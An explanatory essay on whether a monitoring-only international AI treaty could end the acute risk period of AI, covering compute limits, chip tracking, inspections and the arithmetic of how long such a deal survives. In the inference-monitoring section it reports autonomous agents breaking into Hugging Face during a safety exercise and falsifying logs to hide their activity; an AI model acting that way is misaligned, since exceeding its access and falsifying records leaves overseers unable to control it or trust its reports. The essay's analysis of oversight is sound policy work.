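# How a monitoring-only international AI regime could end the acute risk period

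## What is the acute risk period, and what would count as ending it?

A monitoring-only regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international arrangement whose inspectors monitor and restrict the development of advanced AI but build none themselves. No such regime exists, but several groups have proposed one because they fear that companies and states will create machines more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a statement, signed in late 2025 by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other citizens, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports building it. Whether inspectors could help bring about those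 conditions, or could only keep delaying superintelligence, depends in part on what it means for the danger to be over.

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions are slightly stricter, such as the one in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which requires AI to be much smarter than human experts in every cognitive domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across those domains, and most people who worry about superintelligence expect AGI to come first.

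Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is a research problem because a modern AI system's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from them what the system will do in a situation unlike its training. Barnett and Scher think a solution may take decades of dedicated work, though they admit that nobody knows exactly how hard the problem is.

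Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. They measure training compute in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. Compute is an attractive target for regulation because training frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms supply and which inspectors can find and count. Training methods are harder to regulate because they exist in files, published papers and people's heads.

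### Where the phrase comes from

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could plausibly cause an irreversible AI catastrophe and nothing lasting prevents it. Scher and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring cyberattacks, engineered diseases and economic upheaval, but they think humanity would probably survive all of these, so these harms don't count as irreversible here. Their chief fear is a system that permanently takes power from humans. "Lasting" is harder to define than "irreversible", and most of the disagreement about monitoring-only regimes is about what counts as lasting prevention.

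The phrase also has a wider use. The Alignment Forum's *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry from 2022, defines the period as any time when people can destroy civilisation, for instance by nuclear war, ending once humanity has matured and spread across the stars. An agreement about AI could not achieve that on its own, but it might end the acute risk period in the narrower sense, which covers only risks from AI.

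An early use of the term "acute risk period" appears in a December 2017 fundraising appeal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good future to the steps that must come before it. It argued that nobody can yet describe the best long-run future with confidence, and that anyone who rushed to fix one in place would probably make terrible mistakes, so humanity needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgement. But people cannot decide well about irreversible matters under severe time pressure, and the prospect of an AI catastrophe within decades creates that pressure. On this argument, the acute risk period has to end before the stable period can begin.

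MIRI expected a technology to end the acute risk period. It thought at the time that this technology would most likely come from an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed for the job, which its operators would set to a small number of concrete science and engineering tasks. The project building the AGI would need a long enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety, and its staff would need to understand what each part of the system was computing. MIRI granted that other paths to a good outcome existed but thought them less likely.

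MIRI listed a full solution to alignment for autonomous AGI among the tasks for the stable period. So on the 2017 view, the acute risk period could end while the hardest part of alignment was still unsolved, as long as the emergency had passed.

MIRI has since changed its mind about how to end the acute risk period. After the release of ChatGPT made policymakers more willing to discuss extinction, MIRI wrote in a later strategy update that governments might now restrain dangerous AI, and that humanity might take on a "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would halt the advance towards superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts, potentially for decades. The treaty relies on inspectors to end the danger, whereas the 2017 plan relied on a machine, and it is not obvious that inspectors can do the same job.

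### Existential security and theories of victory

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more careful account of safety in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. Existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". In passages collected in Michael Aird's *What is existential security*, Ord divides the task in two. Humanity must *preserve* its potential by getting out of immediate danger, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire. It must also *protect* that potential with lasting safeguards, which he compares to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

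Ord asks that the total risk over all future time stay small, though not zero, which he regards as impossible. A low but constant risk would fail this test, because even a 1% risk per century would bring catastrophe after 100 centuries on average. A halt to AI development clearly counts as preserving, but it is much less clear whether it could also protect.

Corin Katzke applied the idea to AI in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. Military planners use "theory of victory" to mean a description of the conditions that would count as winning and a broad strategy for reaching them. Katzke asks people who want to govern AI to name an endgame, meaning a state in which existential risk from AI is negligible, and to explain how the world gets there.

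Katzke sets a demanding standard for an acceptable endgame: its expected time to failure, the average time before the arrangement breaks down, must be several hundred or thousand years. It must also leave humanity's options open, because a secure but dismal future would not count as success. The strategy for reaching it must be plausible, so it can't depend on persuading every AI company to voluntarily stop at once. Hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify either, because the strategy must tell somebody what to do. The theory as a whole should hold up whether AGI is near or far and whether alignment is easy or hard.

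Nuclear deterrence shows how high this bar is. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet Katzke argues that the world is not existentially secure against nuclear war, because deterrence protects it only as long as the nuclear powers behave roughly like rational agents. A long record without catastrophe is evidence of safety, but it does not establish that the safety will last.

Katzke's definition allows two different standards, since the risk must be negligible "either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can carefully plan its future". A treaty that kept the world safe for two centuries and then collapsed would fail the first standard but might meet the second. Elsewhere in the essay, Katzke leans towards the first, arguing that any risk above negligible makes catastrophe all but certain given enough time. It is better to treat the two separately and to add a third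 standard that the definition doesn't state.

### Three standards for "ended"

One might say that the acute risk period has ended when any of the following holds:

1. Permanence: the risk of an irreversible AI catastrophe is negligible for good.
2. Breathing space: the risk is negligible for long enough that people can choose a course with care.
3. Independence: the risk would stay negligible even if the regime lapsed.

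Permanence and breathing space concern how long safety lasts, whereas independence concerns what it depends on. A treaty that somehow never lapsed could provide permanence without independence, since the world would be safe forever but would always depend on inspectors to keep it safe.

Suppose that from 2030 to 2130 an inspectorate monitors every large cluster of AI chips and stops every attempt to train a forbidden system. In 2131 the two most powerful members quarrel and send the inspectors home. The chips still exist, and the methods for training large models are still in the published research. Within a few years one of the two builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. The inspectorate gave the world a century of breathing space but never independence, because the world's safety always depended on the inspections continuing.

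If researchers had used the century to learn how to align a superintelligence, and every likely builder had good reason to apply what they learned, the inspectors' departure might do no harm. But in that case the researchers would have made the world safe, using the time the inspectors gave them.

A defender of long-lasting regimes may reply that it is unreasonable to want safety that doesn't depend on upkeep. Dikes need maintenance, and nobody says that a well-run country behind dikes is in a state of emergency. This is partly right, but a country can rebuild after a flood, whereas the catastrophe at issue here allows no second attempt. The upkeep could therefore never be allowed to fail badly, which is a great deal to ask of a treaty organisation. What a well-run inspectorate could provide seems better described as breathing space. Calling it the end of the acute risk period would require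 a further account of what happens before the breathing space runs out.

People who favour a halt do not all see it this way. Katzke treats a moratorium, an international ban on AI development beyond some threshold, as a possible endgame, because it guarantees existential security so long as it succeeds. That is true, but the guarantee depends on the moratorium continuing to succeed. Barnett and Scher prefer a halt to every alternative they consider, but list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. They leave open how AI development should proceed afterwards, though they mention a single collaborative project similar to CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together. They see buying time as the first hurdle. Describing a halt as a way to buy time seems more accurate than describing it as an endgame.

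### Inspecting and building

Barnett and Scher mention CERN and also raise the possibility of an "IAEA for AI", which would be a quite different kind of institution. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. An AI inspectorate modelled on it would check what others do and, with the backing of its member states, stop them from doing certain things. CERN builds and runs machines, and an international developer like it would hold a mandate from several states to create advanced AI itself.

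The distinction is old in arms control. Katzke recounts that shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell called for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. States would hand over their existing bombs and the plants that made them. The authority would do far more than inspect, since it would own the bombs and overpower anyone who defied it.

A body that builds AI could in principle end the acute risk period by developing the sort of risk-reducing technology that MIRI had in mind in 2017, or what Katzke calls an AI leviathan, a well-controlled AI system or AI-equipped agency with the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The same body could also cause a catastrophe if its system turned out to be misaligned, or make its own mistakes permanent. A body that only inspects avoids creating these dangers but gives up these tools,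 so it needs another way to end the acute risk period.

Four outcomes could count as ending the acute risk period. The first is a permanent capability ceiling, where states would never allow AI beyond a fixed level and the regime would last forever. The second is a wait for alignment, where the limits would stay in place until researchers had learned to make superintelligence safe. The third is a stepwise rise, where inspectors would gradually loosen the limits while states and companies developed the AI. The fourth is a handover, where the regime would give way to an international developer or supervise one. Scher and colleagues combine the second and fourth in their suggested conditions for lifting their treaty's restrictions, which include a mature science of alignment and a globally monitored development project.

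All four routes have to cope with the fact that inspection does not remove the knowledge of how to build dangerous AI or the incentive to build it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Their draft treaty would restrict such research, which might keep dangerous knowledge from growing but could not remove what researchers already know. Hardware is easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues consider what would follow if states scrapped the existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country that wanted to build superintelligence might then need a decade or more to assemble the infrastructure. That would give other states far longer to intervene, but building superintelligence would still be possible. The draft treaty instead keeps the chips under supervision, so the delay would be shorter if supervision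 ended.

The incentive to build advanced AI may be even harder to remove. The physicist Otto Frisch explained that scientists on the Manhattan Project worked on such a terrible weapon because they were at war and German scientists had very probably had the same idea. States have similar grounds to fear a rival's AI. Unlike a nuclear weapon, advanced AI could also improve medicine and enrich whoever has it, so a state might be tempted to build it even without an enemy. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders inside the treaty may one day weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of breaking the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

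However, a builder that expects to lose control of a superintelligence gains little from building it first, and Katzke observes that building may then be in nobody's interest. A shared fear of losing control would thus deter some projects that inspectors would otherwise have to catch. But that fear would weaken as alignment research advanced, because a government that believes it can control a superintelligence has more to gain from being the first to own one.

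## What would a monitoring-only regime actually do?

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed proposal for a monitoring-only regime. It has fifteen articles and borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control. Member states would stop companies from training AI above a certain scale, gather AI chips in places that inspectors can visit, and let people keep using the AI they already have. The coalition's own staff would test other people's models and develop better tools for inspection. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and leave many technical details to annexes that negotiators would still have to write.

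### Who would run it

The United States and China would lead the coalition and, at first, govern it alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing to stop others, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect that the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else, partly through pressure and partly because members could buy AI chips while outsiders generally could not.

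Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its diplomatic position is delicate. But nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Taiwan lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the US, even though it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An Executive Council, initially just the US and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and update the technical rules, subject to a veto by either Council member. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

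### How much training would be legal

The agreement would treat training runs differently according to how much compute they use:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval, and inspectors could monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, member states would ban training.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, which is training done after a model's initial training on a large dataset. Any additional training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training. Without this rule, a company could keep improving a powerful model that already exists.

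The limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed the maximum by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers have released many such models for anyone to download, so no treaty could recall them. The agreement would leave these models in use and try to stop anyone from training their successors.

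Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit training compute instead, and set the limit low enough to leave a margin for error. Better training methods would shrink that margin, so the agreement would also restrict research into them. The precedent for a limit below what states already possess is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

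The technical body could allow exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP for things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. But the legal range would probably be of little use to a company that wants a better general-purpose chatbot, because any model it could legally train from scratch with 2025 methods would be worse than the best models already on the market.

### Where the chips would be

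Limits on training are hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. Under the agreement, any set of chips that sit together or work together and have more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely come near the limit. MIRI compares a set of that size to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

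Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. After that, governments would update their lists at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

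The 16-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters fits the training limits. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes required, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins.

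A larger hidden cluster would be much faster. On the same assumptions, about 120 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and about 1,200 could reach 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. So a covert project might exceed the top limit before anyone noticed, unless sales records or a whistleblower revealed it.

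Dozens of models have already passed that limit without causing a catastrophe, so this is less alarming than it sounds. To be safe, the regime would need a legal limit far enough below the level at which AI becomes dangerous that a hidden cluster of perhaps a thousand chips could not make up the difference.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The Executive Council could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement with a head start.

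### What the inspectors would look for

Inside a data centre, inspectors would mainly need to distinguish training from inference, which is the running of a finished model. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. Inspectors could therefore insist on connections between chips that are fast enough for inference but too slow for large-scale training. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

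Chips might eventually monitor themselves, but Scher and colleagues think mechanisms that could withstand tampering by a capable state are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Monitoring of military and intelligence data centres could be less intrusive, but inspectors would still have to rule out forbidden training.

All this would let people keep using existing chatbots, and researchers could keep applying AI to fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling. The weakness is that checking that an existing AI is doing nothing dangerous is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that this weakness mattered little, because existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would get harder the longer AI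 advanced before an agreement.

Events in 2026 make their judgement look less secure. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. The agents ran on models that were already trained, so a limit on new training would not have prevented the incident, though it was far less serious than someone building a superintelligence. A regime starting now would probably need to monitor inference more closely than the 2025 draft does.

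States would carry out most of the inspections themselves. The technical body would receive declarations, set standards and pass everything it learned to the US and China. Each country would run its own verification effort with help from its intelligence agencies. Whistleblowers could report violations anonymously and receive asylum abroad.

A state that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. However, every challenge inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council. While the Council has only two members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and the other side would still have its satellites and spies, but nobody could force an inspection of the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

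### One training run

Suppose a laboratory in California plans to train a language model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 512 H100s, which would take about eleven days. A cluster of that size would already be in a declared facility.

Before a training run, the laboratory's report to the technical body would include its training code, its training data and an estimate of the total compute. The body's staff could examine the data under supervision but could not take copies away. They would also agree on a set of small changes that the laboratory's engineers could make during the run.

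An American and a Chinese inspector would then go to the facility and check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both would have to approve it in writing, and either could demand changes. If the engineers had invented a better training algorithm, the inspectors would not let them use it, and its appearance in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

During the training run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it found worrying abilities or behaviour, it could order a pause for as long as it thought necessary. Afterwards it could test the finished model in secret and use the results to adjust the limits for everyone.

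The laboratory might now want to improve its model with another 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The treaty text would forbid this because it limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, but according to the commentary, that limit is meant for models older than the agreement. Negotiators would have to settle which reading applies. The laboratory might also try to evade the limit by splitting the work into several smaller runs. But any run above 10²² FLOP would need fresh approval, so the inspectors would have a chance to notice.

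A laboratory's request to train a new general-purpose model with 10²⁵ FLOP would be rejected at the outset. If the laboratory went ahead, the US government would be obliged to stop it. If the government did not, other members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facility.

### An earlier draft with a stronger agency

The idea began with a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets the same limits on training and on unmonitored chips as the November agreement but gives its international agency more power.

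| | Earlier treaty draft | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Central body | An International Superintelligence Agency that does the monitoring | A technical body that coordinates monitoring by states |
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The US and China at first |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority vote | By consensus |
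| Approval of runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Automatic if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days | Written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Information about declared runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the US and China |

Under the earlier draft, a majority of the Council could approve an inspection of an American or Chinese site over the host's objections. Scher and colleagues dropped this provision because they wanted the agreement to reflect the balance of power between countries. The US and China have most of the frontier developers, and neither is likely to let a council of smaller states overrule it on national security. In the November version, each country relies on its own inspectors and intelligence services, so it has less need to trust an international agency.

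This probably makes the agreement easier to start, but it also makes its survival depend on the relationship between the US and China. If they fell out, the Council couldn't make new decisions, and an emergency change to the limits would expire after a month. An agency with wider membership might keep functioning, though it would struggle to restrain a great power that had stopped cooperating.

A member could also leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year, the others could take steps to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. This might work with a small country, but it is hard to see who could make the US or China give up its chips. If either left, the notice period would mainly serve to warn the other members.

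### How much of this exists

No state has agreed to any such limits. MIRI expects that governments would approach a full agreement in stages. The US and China might first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each tracked the chips and research within its own borders. Officials would then set up secure channels, warn each other of major training runs and periodically disclose what their most powerful systems can do. Next, the two governments would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them. They would then turn the results into a binding agreement and try to persuade other countries to join.

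By late November 2026, the two governments had begun to set up the channels. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also left open which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

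Even a modest channel would take some domestic preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government alerts the other.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has described slightly broader plans. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Ten days later, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI.

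These steps could prevent a misunderstanding or help contain an accident. But they don't limit how much compute a company may use or give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres. An incident channel is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, whereas the draft agreement is meant to stop dangerous training runs.

American chip policy is moving away from the draft. Scher and colleagues would normally let members sell AI chips to one another as long as inspectors could track them, but the US keeps its best chips from China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence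 against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would require the US to give up that lead.

Trump and Xi also disagree publicly about international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi may find this easier to propose because a country that is behind gives up less under a common limit. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

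The White House accord of September 2026 and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter are even further from a monitoring-only regime. The accord is voluntary, so it cannot require a company to stop training at any particular level. The letter can call for restraint, but it provides no inspections to check whether companies comply.

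## Can risk held down year after year add up to safety?

An agreement between the United States and China could look secure in any given year and still have little chance of lasting a century. How long it is likely to last depends on its hazard rate, the chance that it fails in a given year if it has lasted until then. The hazard rate matters for all four ways of ending the acute risk period. A permanent ceiling requires the regime to last forever, and the other three require it to last until the exit is ready.

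### The arithmetic of lasting

Write h(t) for the hazard rate in year t. To reach the end of year T, the regime has to get through every year along the way, so its chance of doing so is

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

If the hazard is constant, each year multiplies the chance of survival by the same number below one, so S(T), the chance of surviving T years, shrinks towards zero, though more slowly if the hazard is lower. At 1% a year, a regime has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, a 37% chance of lasting 100 and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500.

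S(T) can stay above zero forever only if the yearly hazards have a finite sum, so it isn't enough for them to keep falling. Suppose a regime has reached its tenth year and the hazard in each later year t is 1/t, which is about 9% in year 11, 5% in year 20 and 1% in year 100. When we multiply the yearly chances of survival, most of the fractions cancel, and the chance of lasting from year 10 to year T is 10/T. The regime therefore has a 10% chance of reaching year 100 and a 1% chance of reaching year 1,000, and it is certain to fail eventually.

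Suppose the hazard is 10/t² instead. It starts at almost the same level, about 8% in year 11, but falls to 2.5% in year 20 and 0.1% in year 100. This regime has a 38% chance of never failing, while the other is certain to fail eventually. Nobody could tell which of the two regimes they were in by watching it for twenty years.

Even if the yearly hazards have a finite sum, the risk of ever failing may not be negligible. If "negligible" means a 1% chance, the sum can be only about 0.01. Breathing space is easier to achieve because hazards need to stay low only until people have chosen a course.

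### How fragile would a deal be?

Eli Lifland co-wrote Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal to raise AI capability slowly under mutual inspection. He estimates, with wide error bars, a roughly 35–40% chance that an international deal to slow or pause AI would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. He thinks dissolution and impairment contribute about equally to that risk.

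If the risk is constant from year to year, Lifland's estimate implies that a deal has an 8–10% chance of failing each year. The average deal would then last ten to twelve years, and only 5–8% would be intact after 30. Outright dissolution accounts for half of that risk. Counting only dissolutions, 22–27% of deals would still be in force after 30 years, though some would be in poor condition. On either count, the average deal would last far less than the centuries Katzke requires of an acceptable endgame.

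Lifland's figure covers only the first five years, so long-run survival depends heavily on how the hazard changes afterwards. In continuous time, his lower estimate corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.086 a year. If that rate falls smoothly, halving every ten years, the total hazard over all future time is about 1.24, and about 29% of deals survive indefinitely. Most of the total hazard comes in the early years, so if the rate instead stays constant within each decade and halves at the end of it, only about 18% survive.

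The hazard can also appear to fall even when no deal is getting safer. Suppose half of all possible deals are sturdy, with a hazard of 1% a year, and half are fragile, with a hazard of 19%. About 35% of deals then fail within five years, in line with Lifland's lower figure. But 37% are still intact after 30 years, compared with 8% under a constant hazard, and nearly all of these are sturdy. An observer who couldn't tell the two kinds apart would see the hazard drop from 10% in the first year to about 3% after ten, because most of the fragile deals had already failed.

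So Lifland's wide error bars are mildly good news for anyone who hopes a deal will last, because the less certain he is about the failure rate, the more weight he should give to the possibility that the deal is sturdy. But even a sturdy deal will eventually fail if its risk of failing each year stays constant.

For a deal to have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, its risk of collapse would have to average about 0.35% a year. Lifland's estimate is roughly 25 to 30 times higher, though it may well be too high. Supporters of Plan A have run war games in which such regimes often broke down, but a war game compresses years of politics into a short exercise, so it is poor evidence for a yearly rate.

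### A broken deal is not yet a catastrophe

These odds are for whether an agreement lasts. If it failed, the world might still avoid catastrophe, because somebody would also have to build a dangerous system before anyone stopped them. The other states might negotiate a new deal first, or threaten the builder until it gave up.

Suppose, for illustration, that each breakdown carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and that otherwise the states sign a new deal at once. On Lifland's figures, the world would have a 74–77% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 30 years, far better than the 5–8% chance that the original deal would last that long. Over 200 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to 13–18%. Signing a new deal each time slows the decline, but the hazards still sum to infinity, so the chance eventually approaches zero.

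Plan A is partly an attempt to make breakdowns less dangerous, and one of its four principles is to make progress reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal broke down, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since it began, for example through kill switches controlled by the rival. The twelve months' notice of withdrawal in the draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar purpose, but it works only if the departing member gives it.

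A breakdown could also leave the world worse off than if there had been no agreement. The limits might have created an overhang, meaning unused chips or methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability once the limits lapsed. And two governments that had just accused each other of cheating would find it hard to proceed carefully.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose that the states intend to resume development at some point. Each extra year gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also gives the deal another chance to fail. Let q(T) be the chance that things go well if the states deliberately resume after T years, and let b(T) be the chance that things go well if the deal breaks at that point instead. If they plan to wait T years, the overall chance of a good outcome is

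V(T) = S(T) q(T) + ∫₀ᵀ h(t) S(t) b(t) dt.

The first term covers the cases in which the deal lasts until the planned date, and the integral covers those in which it breaks on the way. Differentiating with respect to T gives

V′(T) = S(T) [q′(T) − h(T)(q(T) − b(T))].

A little more waiting helps as long as q′ is greater than h(q − b). Here q′ is the rate at which further delay improves the odds, h is the risk that the deal breaks in the meantime, and q − b is what would be lost if it did.

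Nobody knows the real shape of q, but an invented one shows how the rule works. Let q(T) = 1 − 0.8e^(−T/20). The chance that resuming goes well is then 20% if it happens at once, 71% after 20 years, and 89% after 40 years. Suppose also that every breakdown ends in catastrophe, so b = 0.

With a hazard of 0.086, the best plan is to wait about 5 years, which gives a 25% chance of a good outcome. With a hazard of 0.01, the best plan is to wait about 31 years, and the chance rises to 61%. If the deal is fragile, a long wait can lower the chance of a good outcome. At the higher hazard, a plan to wait 30 years has only a 6% chance of ending well, compared with 20% for not waiting.

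Setting b to zero is too pessimistic if a broken deal is not yet a catastrophe. The table below gives the best wait, in years, under some other assumptions. All the numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Hazard per year | Every break is catastrophic (b = 0) | A break restores the original odds (b = 0.2) | A break halves the current odds (b = q/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.03 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
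| 0.01 | 31 | 36 | 43 |

If a break only puts the world back where it started, a plan to wait can never do worse than resuming at once. If everything researchers had learned stayed useful after a break and everyone used it, the break would do no harm, b would equal q, and the rule would never give the states a reason to stop waiting. At the other extreme, if researchers learned nothing during the wait, q would be flat and the states would have no reason to wait.

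The rule is harder to apply when the hazard is falling, because it covers only one step ahead. With b still at 0 and the rate that starts at 0.086 and halves every ten years, the states should resume at about year 15 under the rule, but from about year 29 waiting is the better choice again. A comparison of whole plans shows that the timing hardly matters. The chance of a good outcome is about 28% whether the states resume after 15, 30 or 60 years, so they need not hurry once the hazard has fallen far enough.

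Waiting also exposes the world to dangers unrelated to the deal. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares some of these dangers with the benefit of delay, using estimates by Toby Ord. In its example, delaying superintelligence by a year lowers the risk from AI by about 1% and raises the risk from natural catastrophes by only 0.0001%. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, about 1 in 1,000 per century, is also too small to change the comparison.

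Lifland gives more weight to background dangers. Even if a deal were very unlikely to decline, he would want a paused world to aim for superintelligence within around 30–100 years, because of pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects. Pandemics and nuclear war seem to shorten the best wait only slightly. Ord puts the total existential risk by 2100 at one in six, or roughly 0.2% a year. Adding all of that, including the risk from AI, to a hazard of 0.01 would shorten the best wait in the first column from 31 years to 28. A nuclear war would probably matter more by destroying the deal than by ending civilisation, and in that case it belongs in h.

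### Does the danger pass by itself?

People have long disagreed about whether the risks to humanity as a whole can fall in this way. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves and have not yet learned to restrain it. He thought that those that survive become relatively safe.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a great deal depends on this hypothesis and that the evidence for it is thin. If existential risk stays at 20% per century forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century of human life, because a later catastrophe will soon end humanity anyway. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% per century after two centuries, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. But if the risk takes 50 centuries to fall, the cut is again worth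 only a tenth of a century.

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left. Likewise, the time a regime gains is worth much more if the danger will soon pass.

One reason to expect the danger to pass is that humanity might grow wiser. Ord treats humanity as a young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that Ord says little about why this should happen or how it would reduce risk so much. Some governments have created bodies to represent future generations, but voters may reject a system that gives the future much more weight than they do. This objection is awkward for a monitoring-only regime, which may have to ask voters to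 forgo new technology for decades.

Settling other planets would not help soon enough either. Thorstad points out that a superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth would have little trouble defeating a few colonists on Mars.

The economic argument for a falling hazard is better developed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a planner who divides a society's output between consumption and safety. When people are poor, extra consumption matters a lot to them, so the planner accepts risky technologies. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

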